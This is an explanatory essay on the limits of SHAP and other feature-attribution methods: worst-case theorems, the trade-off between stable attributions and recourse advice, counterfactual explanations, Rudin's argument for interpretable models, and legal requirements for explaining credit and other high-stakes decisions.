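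So attributions can support a reliable conclusion when the question is narrow and the calculation fits it. The repair relies on the unrealistic inputs that many critics of marginal SHAP object to, because the model's dependence can be hidden there. It also applies to the model as a whole. A small average does not rule out a large effect on a few people, so it is of little help to an applicant who wants to know how the model behaves on inputs near their own.

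### Querying the model directly

A more obvious way to answer local questions is to change the input and run the model again. In the one-feature example, running the model at 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7 gives outputs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The output falls as the feature increases, and the applicant would lose approval somewhere between 1.6 and 1.7.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach once the user has stated a precise question, and they prove a guarantee for it. In their analysis, about 20,000 evaluations are typically enough. That is a lot for one question, but fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Hwang and colleagues' Kernel SHAP runs needed for each applicant.

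The number of model evaluations needed can grow exponentially with the number of features that change together. If ten features can each take ten values, changing them one at a time requires 90 extra evaluations, but trying every combination requires 10 billion. Answering a question such as "what if my income were $2,000 higher?" by querying the model directly therefore takes far less computation than mapping the complete decision boundary.

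Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, query the model with changes to one feature at a time. A feature's score is the share of its feasible changes that would produce the desired prediction. In their example, the model refuses credit to a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

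A single number doesn't show that an applicant who repaid two of the three loans would be refused again. A score of zero for every feature can mean either that no feasible change would reverse the decision or that the applicant would have to change several features at once to reverse it.

The explanation cards from Günther and colleagues add direct queries of the model to a SHAP plot. The provider varies one feature for every patient in a local region and records how the model's prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two dotted lines around the SHAP values. The doctor can read the plot as an approximate effect of the feature if the lines are close together. The card warns against this reading when they are far apart, as for the heart patient whose predicted risk fell with age.

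The closest input with a different prediction is the most direct explanation of the decision boundary. Günther and colleagues prove that it is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because every closer input must have the same prediction as the original. In the one-feature example, the boundary is at 1.6, so the bank would approve anyone within 0.1 of the applicant. This guarantee holds only for the closest such input. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually search by trial and error, and if they find one that is merely close, the inputs in between may have different predictions from the original.

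### Do worst-case theorems describe real models?

A natural objection to these theorems is that they allow for models nobody would train, such as a bank's tree that puts a tiny leaf with an arbitrary output around each of 1,000 applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that structure in the data or the training process could make attributions more useful than their theorem guarantees.

A rule with no guarantee can still be right most of the time. Suppose dividing a SHAP value by the distance from the average always gives the correct direction for 90% of the models that banks use, and gives it half the time for the rest. The rule would be correct 95% of the time, but its guaranteed sensitivity and specificity would still add up to no more than 1, because they depend on the worst model. Günther and colleagues likewise count an explanation as informative only if it excludes some predictions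 with certainty, and they leave probable conclusions to future work.

Their theorem about trees also assumes continuous features, so that two people almost never share an exact value. Credit data often contain yes-or-no answers and small whole numbers, which many applicants share. Another result from Günther and colleagues, which seems closer to this case, shows that SHAP is informative if the model is constant within each cell of a fixed grid and every cell can contain data. But if all the data lie on the diagonal of a two-dimensional grid, so that the features are perfectly correlated, SHAP is uninformative for models with an average output of zero.

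SHAP can give the wrong direction for a feature's effect even in ordinary models. Take the model x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output is 1/3, so the SHAP value is x² − 1/3, which is about −0.08 at x = 0.5. Since 0.5 is above the average of x, the rule for linear models implies that raising x would lower the output, but the output would rise. Across all inputs, the rule gives the correct direction only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for some simple polynomial models, the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

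Besides the heart patient, Cheon and colleagues describe a person who was refused credit by an XGBoost model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data. The person could not have reversed the decision by changing any one of the four features with the largest SHAP values. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have reversed it. Including age among the four was not an error, because age can affect a prediction even though nobody can change it. But the four also included credit utilization, the share of available credit that a person is using, and no feasible change to it alone would have led to approval.

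Researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases show that it occurs in practice but not how often. The networks that Bilodeau and colleagues tested are better evidence of its frequency and suggest that the problem is common.

Günther and colleagues concede that a bank is unlikely to use a very odd decision function, but they argue that the applicant has no way of knowing this. This is a good argument when the bank gives the applicant only SHAP values. A developer who uses SHAP to look for bugs, however, can check any suspicion by running the model again. The bank can do the same on the applicant's behalf, and a single evaluation can show whether $2,000 more income would change the current model's decision.

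## The conflict between stable attributions and advice on changing a decision

An applicant who was refused a loan wants an explanation that helps them get it. Explanations do well on tests of input stability if they barely change between similar applicants. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no attribution method can be both helpful in this way and stable. Their theorem applies to any method that returns a single list of numbers, one per feature, while the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies only to complete and linear methods.

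### Recourse sensitivity and robustness

Recourse is a change that a person could make to their features to obtain a different decision. Fokkema and colleagues describe the person's goal with a utility function u(x, y), which measures how much the person values changing their features from x to y. The person is satisfied if this value reaches a threshold τ. They can change their features by a distance of at most δ, and other constraints can rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

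An attribution φ(x) can be read as an arrow that shows which features to raise and which to lower. The method is recourse sensitive if, for everyone who can reach a satisfactory y,

φ(x) = α × (y − x) for at least one such y and some α > 0

The attribution only has to point towards one change that works, and its length doesn't matter. If no change within reach works, the attribution can be anything. It can also be zero for someone who is already satisfied, because y may then equal x.

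A method is robust if φ is continuous, which is a weak requirement. Sarpong and Commey list continuity as an axiom for attributions, along with the stricter requirement that φ have a finite Lipschitz constant.

The theorem shows that, for any positive δ and almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

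### One feature with two routes to approval

Suppose a bank scores applicants with x² − 1 and approves anyone who scores at least 0, so approval requires x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. Applicants can change x by at most 1.2.

| Refused applicant's x | Moving left | Moving right | Attribution must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and −0.2 | can succeed | fails | negative |
| From −0.2 to 0.2 | can succeed | can succeed | anything except zero |
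| Between 0.2 and 1 | fails | can succeed | positive |

At −0.5, a move of 0.5 to the left is enough, but even the longest possible move to the right falls short, at 0.7. At 0.5, only a move to the right works. A continuous attribution that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 must be zero somewhere in between. According to the table, this can only happen between −0.2 and 0.2, where the applicant could get the loan by moving in either direction. An applicant at that zero gets no advice from the attribution.

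The conflict in this example depends on how far people can move. If the limit were 0.8, nobody strictly between −0.2 and 0.2 could reach approval, so the attribution could pass through zero there without misdirecting anyone who could be approved. If the limit were 2 or more, every refused applicant could succeed by moving left, so the same negative attribution would work for all of them. The conflict arises when the limit is at least 1 but less than 2. Fokkema and colleagues find it over the same range for a two-feature model that refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1. A limit outside this range would not rule out the conflict for other models, because the proof of the theorem scales the model to fit any δ.

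Few banks would approve both extremes of a feature and refuse the middle, but more ordinary rules cause the same problem. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with enough income or enough savings, and applicants can move a distance of 1 on suitably scaled features. Someone who is 0.99 short on income and 1.01 short on savings can succeed only by raising income, while someone with those shortfalls reversed can succeed only by raising savings. The advice therefore has to switch between two very similar people. Advising both to split the move evenly would help neither, since a move of length 1 would then add only about 0.71 to each feature.

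Sengupta and colleagues prove that if a model's output jumps, an explanation that follows the model's local behavior must jump too. The conflict here arises even when the output is smooth, as with x² − 1.

### Counterexamples for common methods

If a model is continuous, so are its marginal SHAP values for a fixed set of background data, because they are weighted sums of the model's outputs. By the theorem, these values must therefore sometimes fail to provide recourse. SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it must sometimes fail as well. For the model x², SmoothGrad's attribution is 2x. Its sign gives the direction that raises the score, except at x = 0, where the attribution is zero even though moving in either direction would raise the score.

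For integrated gradients, Fokkema and colleagues use the model e^(−x²), a baseline of 0 and a person who wants to lower the output. The attribution is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Suppose the person is at x = 2, can move by 1 and wants to halve the output. Moving right by 0.17 would be enough, but the attribution is −0.98, which points left, where the output is higher. (The paper describes integrated gradients as continuous by design. That holds if the model's gradient is continuous, but not for the maximum function discussed earlier.)

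They also built a small image classifier that accepts a profile picture if the person stands out from the background. Its score is the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and the cutoff requires a difference of about 77 on the 0-to-255 scale. This repeats the one-feature example with contrast in place of x. For one rejected picture, the gradient-based methods and LIME with automatically chosen regions pointed to a change that would increase the contrast, but SHAP did not. For another, every method gave a flat map, with every pixel at zero for the gradient methods, a tiny negative value for SHAP, and a large positive value for LIME with hand-chosen regions. Brightening or darkening all the pixels together leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these maps would have helped.

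SHAP also fails as advice in cases where stability and good advice are compatible. Even in a linear model that rewards income, the SHAP value of a below-average income is negative, so if it is read as the direction in which to change the input, the applicant should earn less. SHAP values were never meant to be read this way, so this failure is mostly a warning against using them as advice. But the theorem still applies to more sophisticated readings, because any rule that turns SHAP values into advice continuously is itself a continuous attribution method.

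### Models without the conflict

Fokkema and colleagues prove that both properties can hold if the model is continuous, people may change any feature and the set of approved inputs is convex. A set is convex if every point on the straight line between two of its members is also in the set. The attribution that has both properties is the change that leads to the nearest approved input.

Linear models meet this condition. A bank that requires both enough income and enough savings also meets it, but a bank that accepts either one does not. The conflict also disappears if the one-feature example is reversed, so that the bank approves everyone between −1 and 1. The attribution can then be positive on the left, negative on the right, and zero in the middle, where nobody needs advice.

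For other models, the nearest approved input can still change continuously wherever it is unique. In the one-feature example, the only exception is x = 0. Fokkema and colleagues warn against ignoring this single point because everyone close to it has a near neighbor who gets the opposite advice.

Sometimes a better description of the features removes the problem. The model x² − 1 is linear in x², so the bank could tell everyone to increase x² and let them choose the direction. For the profile pictures, "increase the contrast" would be good advice even when the person and the background are equally bright.

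### What a stability score leaves out

The jump in the one-feature example occurs between the two decision boundaries, where the nearest approved input switches from one side to the other. At −0.01 the nearest approved input is −1, and at 0.01 it is 1, so the recommended change goes from −0.99 to +0.99. This would be a severe failure on a stability test. Yet either applicant could reach either approved input by moving at most 1.01.

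Suppose refused applicants are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the background data are spread evenly between −2 and 2. The table compares four kinds of advice, where a negative number means "move left" and a positive number means "move right".

| Method | Attribution | Largest change per unit of x | Refused applicants it can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for everyone | −1 | 0 | 60% |
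| SHAP | x² − 4/3 | 2 | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 2x | 2 | all except at x = 0 |
| Change to nearest approved input | −1 − x or 1 − x | no limit | 100% |

The constant attribution is perfectly stable but fails to help 40% of applicants, while the least stable method helps all of them. SHAP and SmoothGrad have the same worst-case stability, but SHAP does no better than the constant because it is negative for every refused applicant. Dividing the SHAP value by the distance from the average, as for a linear model, does worse and helps only 20% of applicants, because the result always points towards the average.

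The theorem still matters in practice even though SmoothGrad does well here, because SmoothGrad's attribution shrinks to almost nothing for inputs near zero. An applicant at 0.01 gets an attribution of 0.02 and might conclude that the feature hardly matters, although changing it is the only way to get the loan. Rescaling all the attributions to the same length would bring back the jump.

Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should come first when the purpose is to help people change a decision, and that stability is worth having where it does not reduce recourse. It is therefore hard to judge the large shifts in SHAP values that Käsbohrer and colleagues found without also checking whether following the explanation would have changed the decision.

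### Offering several options

Fokkema and colleagues also propose returning every direction that works. In the one-feature example, applicants from −0.2 to 0.2 would see both options and the others would see one. An option can still appear or disappear at ±0.2, but a small change in the feature never replaces an applicant's only option with its opposite.

In *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, Leofante and Potyka (2023) return a list of all counterfactuals whose distance from the applicant is within ε of the smallest possible. If the applicant's features change by less than ε/2, the previous nearest counterfactual always stays on the list, because its distance grows by less than ε/2 and the smallest distance shrinks by less than ε/2, which keeps the gap between them below ε. Counterfactuals close to the ε limit can still drop off after an arbitrarily small change.

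With continuous features, the full list of counterfactuals is usually infinite. Leofante and Potyka therefore start from real examples that received the desired decision, keep nearby ones that lie in clearly different directions, and search along the line from the input to each one for the point where the decision changes. They compared this method with DiCE by making small random changes to inputs and measuring the distance between the lists produced before and after, with at most five counterfactuals per list. On a diabetes dataset, the average distance was 0.09 for their method and 0.18 for DiCE.

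Their counterfactuals were also about half as far from the original input, at 0.52 compared with 1.06. Relative to the size of the recommended changes, the two methods were equally steady on these data. Smaller changes are an advantage, but not evidence of greater stability. On a dataset of online news popularity, their method remained steadier after the same adjustment. Offering several counterfactuals does not guarantee consistency either. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) notes that diverse lists can differ even for identical inputs.

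The responsiveness scores proposed by Cheon and colleagues avoid the conflict in the one-feature example by leaving out the direction of change. If every move of up to 1.2 is equally likely, the score is 1/6 for x between −0.2 and 0.2 and rises smoothly towards 1/2 at the boundaries. Every refused applicant can learn from the score that changing x could work, but not whether to increase or decrease it.

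### When a counterfactual serves better

A counterfactual is usually more useful than an attribution to someone who wants to change a decision. It specifies what to change and by how much, and it always provides recourse if the search finds the nearest approved input among those the person can reach. SHAP values are still better for explaining why a score differs from the average.

A list of reasons can also reveal errors. As Cheon and colleagues explain, US law requires lenders to tell applicants the "principal reasons" for a refusal, partly so that people can spot false information or discrimination. An applicant whose file contains someone else's debt would want to see that debt on the list, even if raising their income would be the easiest way to get approved.

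Some people cannot change the decision, and recourse sensitivity places no requirement on the explanations they receive. In an example from Cheon and colleagues, the most accurate model approves people under 60 who have at least $60,000 in savings and refuses everyone else. For someone over 60 with low savings, SHAP gives age and savings −1/8 each when the example's own data serve as the background, but saving more would not change the decision. A complete search for a counterfactual the person could achieve would correctly find none. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation in such cases and alerting the developers or regulators.

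Counterfactual advice also assumes that the bank will still use the same model when the applicant returns. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that if many applicants follow the advice, the data change, and a model refitted to those data may refuse the people who followed it. A bank could prevent this by promising to honor its advice for a fixed period, but it would then bear the cost if the advice had raised people's scores without making them more likely to repay. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024) concludes that recourse can harm a population as a whole, even though it is meant to help the individuals who receive it.

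## Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use models that people can read, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. She objects to the starting point of SHAP research, which usually takes a model that nobody can read and asks how best to explain it.

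Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow. What counts as interpretable depends on the field. For tabular data, it often means a model with few terms, because people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once.

### Why an explanation can mislead

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so any such explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of defendants is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group they are in.

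An imitation can also make the right predictions from the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race, because race mattered in the linear model even after it accounted for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all.

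For example, suppose a score falls steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then levels off. A straight line can't fit that curve, so if one racial group has more very young defendants, the fitted model can use race to make up part of the error. This answers the charge that COMPAS takes race as an input, but whether its scores are fair to each group is a separate question.

Rudin also criticizes saliency maps, the heat maps that show which pixels matter to an image classifier. In her example, two maps of the same dog photograph look nearly the same, though one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Readers can't see this problem in papers that show only the map for the correct label.

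The remaining objections are about using a black box in practice. Many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and those who do know can't tell how much to adjust the score. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and such errors sometimes change bail decisions.

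These practical objections are weaker arguments for readable models. A judge could see from a list of inputs that the charge is missing, and a shorter form would reduce typing errors even if the model stayed secret. COMPAS is also an odd example of a black box. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it.

### Three rules instead of 130 inputs

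Rudin sets COMPAS against a model from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop. This is the whole model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if they are aged 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
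4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin writes that this list and COMPAS had similar true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida, but does not give the rates.

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the training examples to be included. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 when five would be enough. CORELS proves that its list is the best by this measure. It uses theorems to rule out large parts of the search, and finished in under a minute on the Florida data.

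Another kind of interpretable model is a scoring system, which adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin gives an example with five lines, including +1 for an age at release of 18 to 24 and −1 for 40 or over. The total gives the risk of arrest within three years.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A bank could also use a list of sufficient grounds for refusal as its model, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a short credit history and at least one bad past trade". The list might have hundreds of entries, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies to them, because that entry guarantees refusal whatever else is in their file. Huang and Marques-Silva look for guarantees of this kind in black boxes, where they can be very hard to compute, but the bank can read them directly from its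 list.

Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The ban would need a regulator to decide how close counts as equal, and Rudin concedes that applying it too broadly could deter companies from useful work. The reporting requirement avoids that decision and would produce the accuracy figures the two sides dispute.

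### How far the argument reaches SHAP

Rudin's paper never mentions SHAP, Shapley values or LIME. Later work, such as *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), cites it against them by name. Some of Rudin's objections apply to SHAP much more than others.

The 90% argument does not carry over directly. Kernel SHAP does fit a second model, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write as

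g(S) = v(∅) + Σ φᵢ, summed over the features i in S

But this model approximates the payoffs for coalitions of one applicant's features and makes no predictions about other applicants. It must match the original model's prediction exactly when every feature is present, so SHAP values add up to the right total for every applicant, rather than for only nine in ten.

SHAP discards information. With ten features there are 1,024 payoffs, which SHAP reduces to one value per feature plus the payoff with nothing known, or eleven numbers in all. Suppose a model has two features, and the payoff is 0 with neither known, 1 with both, *a* with only the first and *b* with only the second. The SHAP values are (1 + *a* − *b*)/2 and (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, so they depend only on the difference between *a* and *b*. Each feature gets 1/2 whether *a* and *b* are both 0.2 or both 0.9. Yet under the baseline rule,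 if an applicant's second feature fell to its baseline value, the payoff would drop from 1 to 0.2 in the first case and only to 0.9 in the second.

Applied to SHAP, Rudin's point is that a list of numbers short enough to read leaves out most of what the model would do, and the reader can't tell from the list what is missing. Theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues and by Günther and colleagues make versions of this precise.

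The race example can apply to SHAP only if race is one of the model's inputs and SHAP uses the conditional removal rule. SHAP can then give race credit even if the model ignores it, much as ProPublica's regression may have done.

Rudin's husky and flute example is less of a problem for SHAP. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over all classes, and Shapley values are additive, so each image region's SHAP values must add up to zero over the classes. A region that counts in favor of one class must therefore count against at least one other. With only two classes, one map is the negative of the other, although the two will look identical if the software plots absolute values. Rudin's deeper objection still applies, because a value of +0.10 for a patch of fur doesn't show how the network used the fur.

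Rudin also suggests calling most explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". That describes SHAP well, since its values are averages.

### Where SHAP recovers the model

SHAP loses almost no information when the model is additive, a sum of one function per feature. Günther and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg that each marginal SHAP value in such a model equals the model's term for that feature, shifted to average zero. Conversely, if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model is additive.

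The scoring system above is additive in the log-odds, which equal the score minus 1. Suppose 20% of the background data are aged 18 to 24 and 30% are 40 or over, so the average number of points for age is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The SHAP value of age is then +1.1 for a 20-year-old, +0.1 for a 30-year-old and −0.9 for a 50-year-old. Each value is exactly one point below the previous one, as on the score sheet. Anyone who collected SHAP values for people of every age could rebuild the score sheet's lines for age, up to a constant.

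The match fails if SHAP explains the probability instead. Going from 0 to 1 point raises the risk by 23 percentage points, but going from 3 to 4 raises it by only 7, so the effect of age depends on the other answers. The match also fails under the conditional rule, which credits age partly for what age reveals about prior arrests.

Rudin claims that a perfect explanation makes the black box unnecessary. SHAP fits this claim because it is easiest to trust when the model is a sum of simple curves, which a court or bank could publish instead of SHAP values.

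### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box and explain it. An additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further and say one can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

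Their tutorial includes a theorem that helps to explain why simple models can compete. If an algorithm chooses among N models using n training examples, then with 95% probability every one of those models satisfies

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[ (ln N + ln 20) / 2n ]

With a million possible rule lists and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.03. A richer family of models can fit the training data more closely, but its guarantee is weaker. The theorem doesn't determine whether any of the million lists has a low training error, so we need experiments to find out.

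Recent experiments mostly find a small performance gap between black boxes and interpretable models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the additive model misranked 100 of every thousand such pairs and the black box 83. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost on two of six datasets and was slightly less accurate on the other four, though its developers ran these tests themselves.

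Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Boosted additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers. No method was reliably best on yes-or-no questions, so an organization would have to try several. Methods that aim for very short models took much longer to train. Someone who tests one weak interpretable model and gives up could easily overestimate the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

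Meanwhile, black boxes for tables have improved. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 datasets, tuned neural networks and boosted trees led it with similar ratings. Foundation models, which make predictions for a new table without further training, have since overtaken them. *TabFM* (2026) beat each baseline, including tuned tree ensembles, in most head-to-head comparisons. In *TabAbax* (2026), the top foundation model on a leaderboard of 99 methods won about 95% of its comparisons.

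These results count against the claim in Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many problems with noisy outcomes because they can't. But the rankings are based on wins, so a model that is 0.1% better on every dataset ranks first. They don't measure how much accuracy a bank would give up by using a scoring system.

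Whether interpretability reduces accuracy also depends on how strictly one defines "interpretable". Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models with terms for pairs of features are known as glass boxes, yet the surfaces they learn are often too jagged for anyone to check against what they know. Koike restricted each pair's surface to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as an ordinary additive model and nearly as accurate as the jagged ones. Some of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability seems to return when people must be able to read the model.

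### Many equally good models

Rudin's theoretical argument uses what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: many datasets have a large number of models that are about equally accurate. These models form the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

Noise enlarges the set of models with near-best accuracy. If two people with identical files can have different outcomes, even the best possible model might be right only 70% of the time. Accuracy measured on 1,000 people would then have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so models whose accuracy differs by one point can be hard to tell apart. Noise also makes complex models do worse on new data, which pushes analysts towards simpler families of models. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, as when a smoother function lies close to a wiggly polynomial.

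Rudin quotes an early case from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley found that every model with 27 to 36 features performed the same on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights.

This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular dataset. The family of simple models has to approximate the good complex models, and someone has to find the right simple model. The argument is much weaker where outcomes have little noise. Rudin includes image recognition and language among these cases and accepts that complex networks dominate both.

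The Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict about equally well, poses a difficulty for SHAP. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of this set of models. A rule list is also just one member of the set, and two lists that are each right about 90% of people can disagree about as many as 20% of them. Rudin sees this choice of models as an advantage, since experts can pick the list that makes most sense to them. It is less welcome to a defendant whose liberty depends on which list they pick, although being able to read the list at least gives the defendant something specific to challenge.

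### The case for explaining anyway

Images and text are the obvious difficulty for a general ban on black boxes. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images. It might match a bird's head to one stored head and its throat to one stored throat, then add up the similarities to predict that the bird is a sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. However, a deep network still computes the similarities, so people can see which parts matched but not always why. For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes models that fix before training which concepts exist and what it means for one to be absent, a choice that SHAP leaves to whoever computes the explanation.

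Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. They point out that doctors already rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgment. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar comparison and recommends refining explanations and testing them systematically.

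Hatherley and colleagues point out in a footnote that the comparison with human experts has a limit. Suppose a manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, when the real reason is fear for their own job. The budget might be a good justification, but finding more money would not change the manager's mind. Likewise, acting on the wrong reason would not help a refused borrower get the loan.

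Their best evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box's output alone. They followed more of its correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues also report studies that found the opposite, including one in which explanations worsened the joint performance of people and AI.

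Some defenders of black boxes would drop explanations altogether, on the grounds that a system's proven accuracy is enough to justify relying on it. Theunissen and Browning (2022) describe this view in *Putting explainable AI in context* and find both it and the demand for case-by-case explanations limited. They recommend "institutional explanations", which cover matters such as who designed a system and how they guarded against bias. These could help a hospital choose a product, but they would not show whether the product is wrong about a particular patient.

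The two sides come closest on debugging. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from a particular kind of machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin says that even an explained black box would have revealed this. A developer who sees the word highlighted on a heat map can cover it and run the model again to check whether the model relies on it, so the explanation only has to identify a possible cue to test. However, Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which explanations could fail to reveal false cues that users did not already know about.

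Explanations can also introduce their own bugs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports that the obvious way to read LIME's output reversed the sign of every explanation, a problem found while the paper's tests were being developed. This supports Rudin's warning that an explained black box leaves people with two models to troubleshoot.

The same researchers also reply to Rudin more directly. They turned explanations back into predictors and found that these were only slightly less accurate than the black box, so they conclude that an accurate black box with explanations gives up little. But if a readable predictor built from explanations is nearly as accurate as the black box, a court could use that predictor instead.

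### Do SHAP values help people decide?

The fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from any version of SHAP, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. Participants always saw the model's score, with or without a SHAP bar chart. Depending on the version, the chart multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.76 to 1.19, and none of these estimates differed reliably from 1. For the version with the highest estimate, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people are right 70% of the time without an explanation, multiplying their odds by 1.7 would raise that to 80%.

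The conditional rule multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. The marginal rule multiplied them by 1.11, which is compatible with no effect. An explanation that makes an analyst more confident but not more accurate may be doing harm.

The radiologists may have done better because they could check the heat map by looking at the highlighted tissue for a lesion. An analyst who reads that the transaction amount contributed +0.12 has nothing comparable to look at. Neither experiment compared explanations with giving people a readable model, the comparison most important to Rudin's argument.

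### What the law asks for

Rudin complained in 2018 that European data protection law required only an explanation, without making clear whether it had to be accurate or complete. The law has since become more detailed. According to Günther and colleagues, the General Data Protection Regulation requires some form of explanation for people subject to fully automated decisions. They cite a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet.

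The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. After amendments in 2026, this duty applies from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products. For most of the listed systems, Article 86 lets people ask the organization using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or rights. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

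Günther and colleagues describe these rules as calling for usable explanations without prescribing a type of model. They suggest that their explanation cards could help organizations comply. A list of SHAP values alone would probably not give a "clear and meaningful" explanation to someone who doesn't know what the values are averages of.

US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing an applicant. A bank that uses a scoring system can find those reasons in the lines where the applicant lost the most points. It has to choose what to measure the loss against, such as the best possible score or the average applicant's score, but it can state that choice in a sentence. A bank that ranks reasons with Kernel SHAP also has to choose a rule for removing features and a set of background data.
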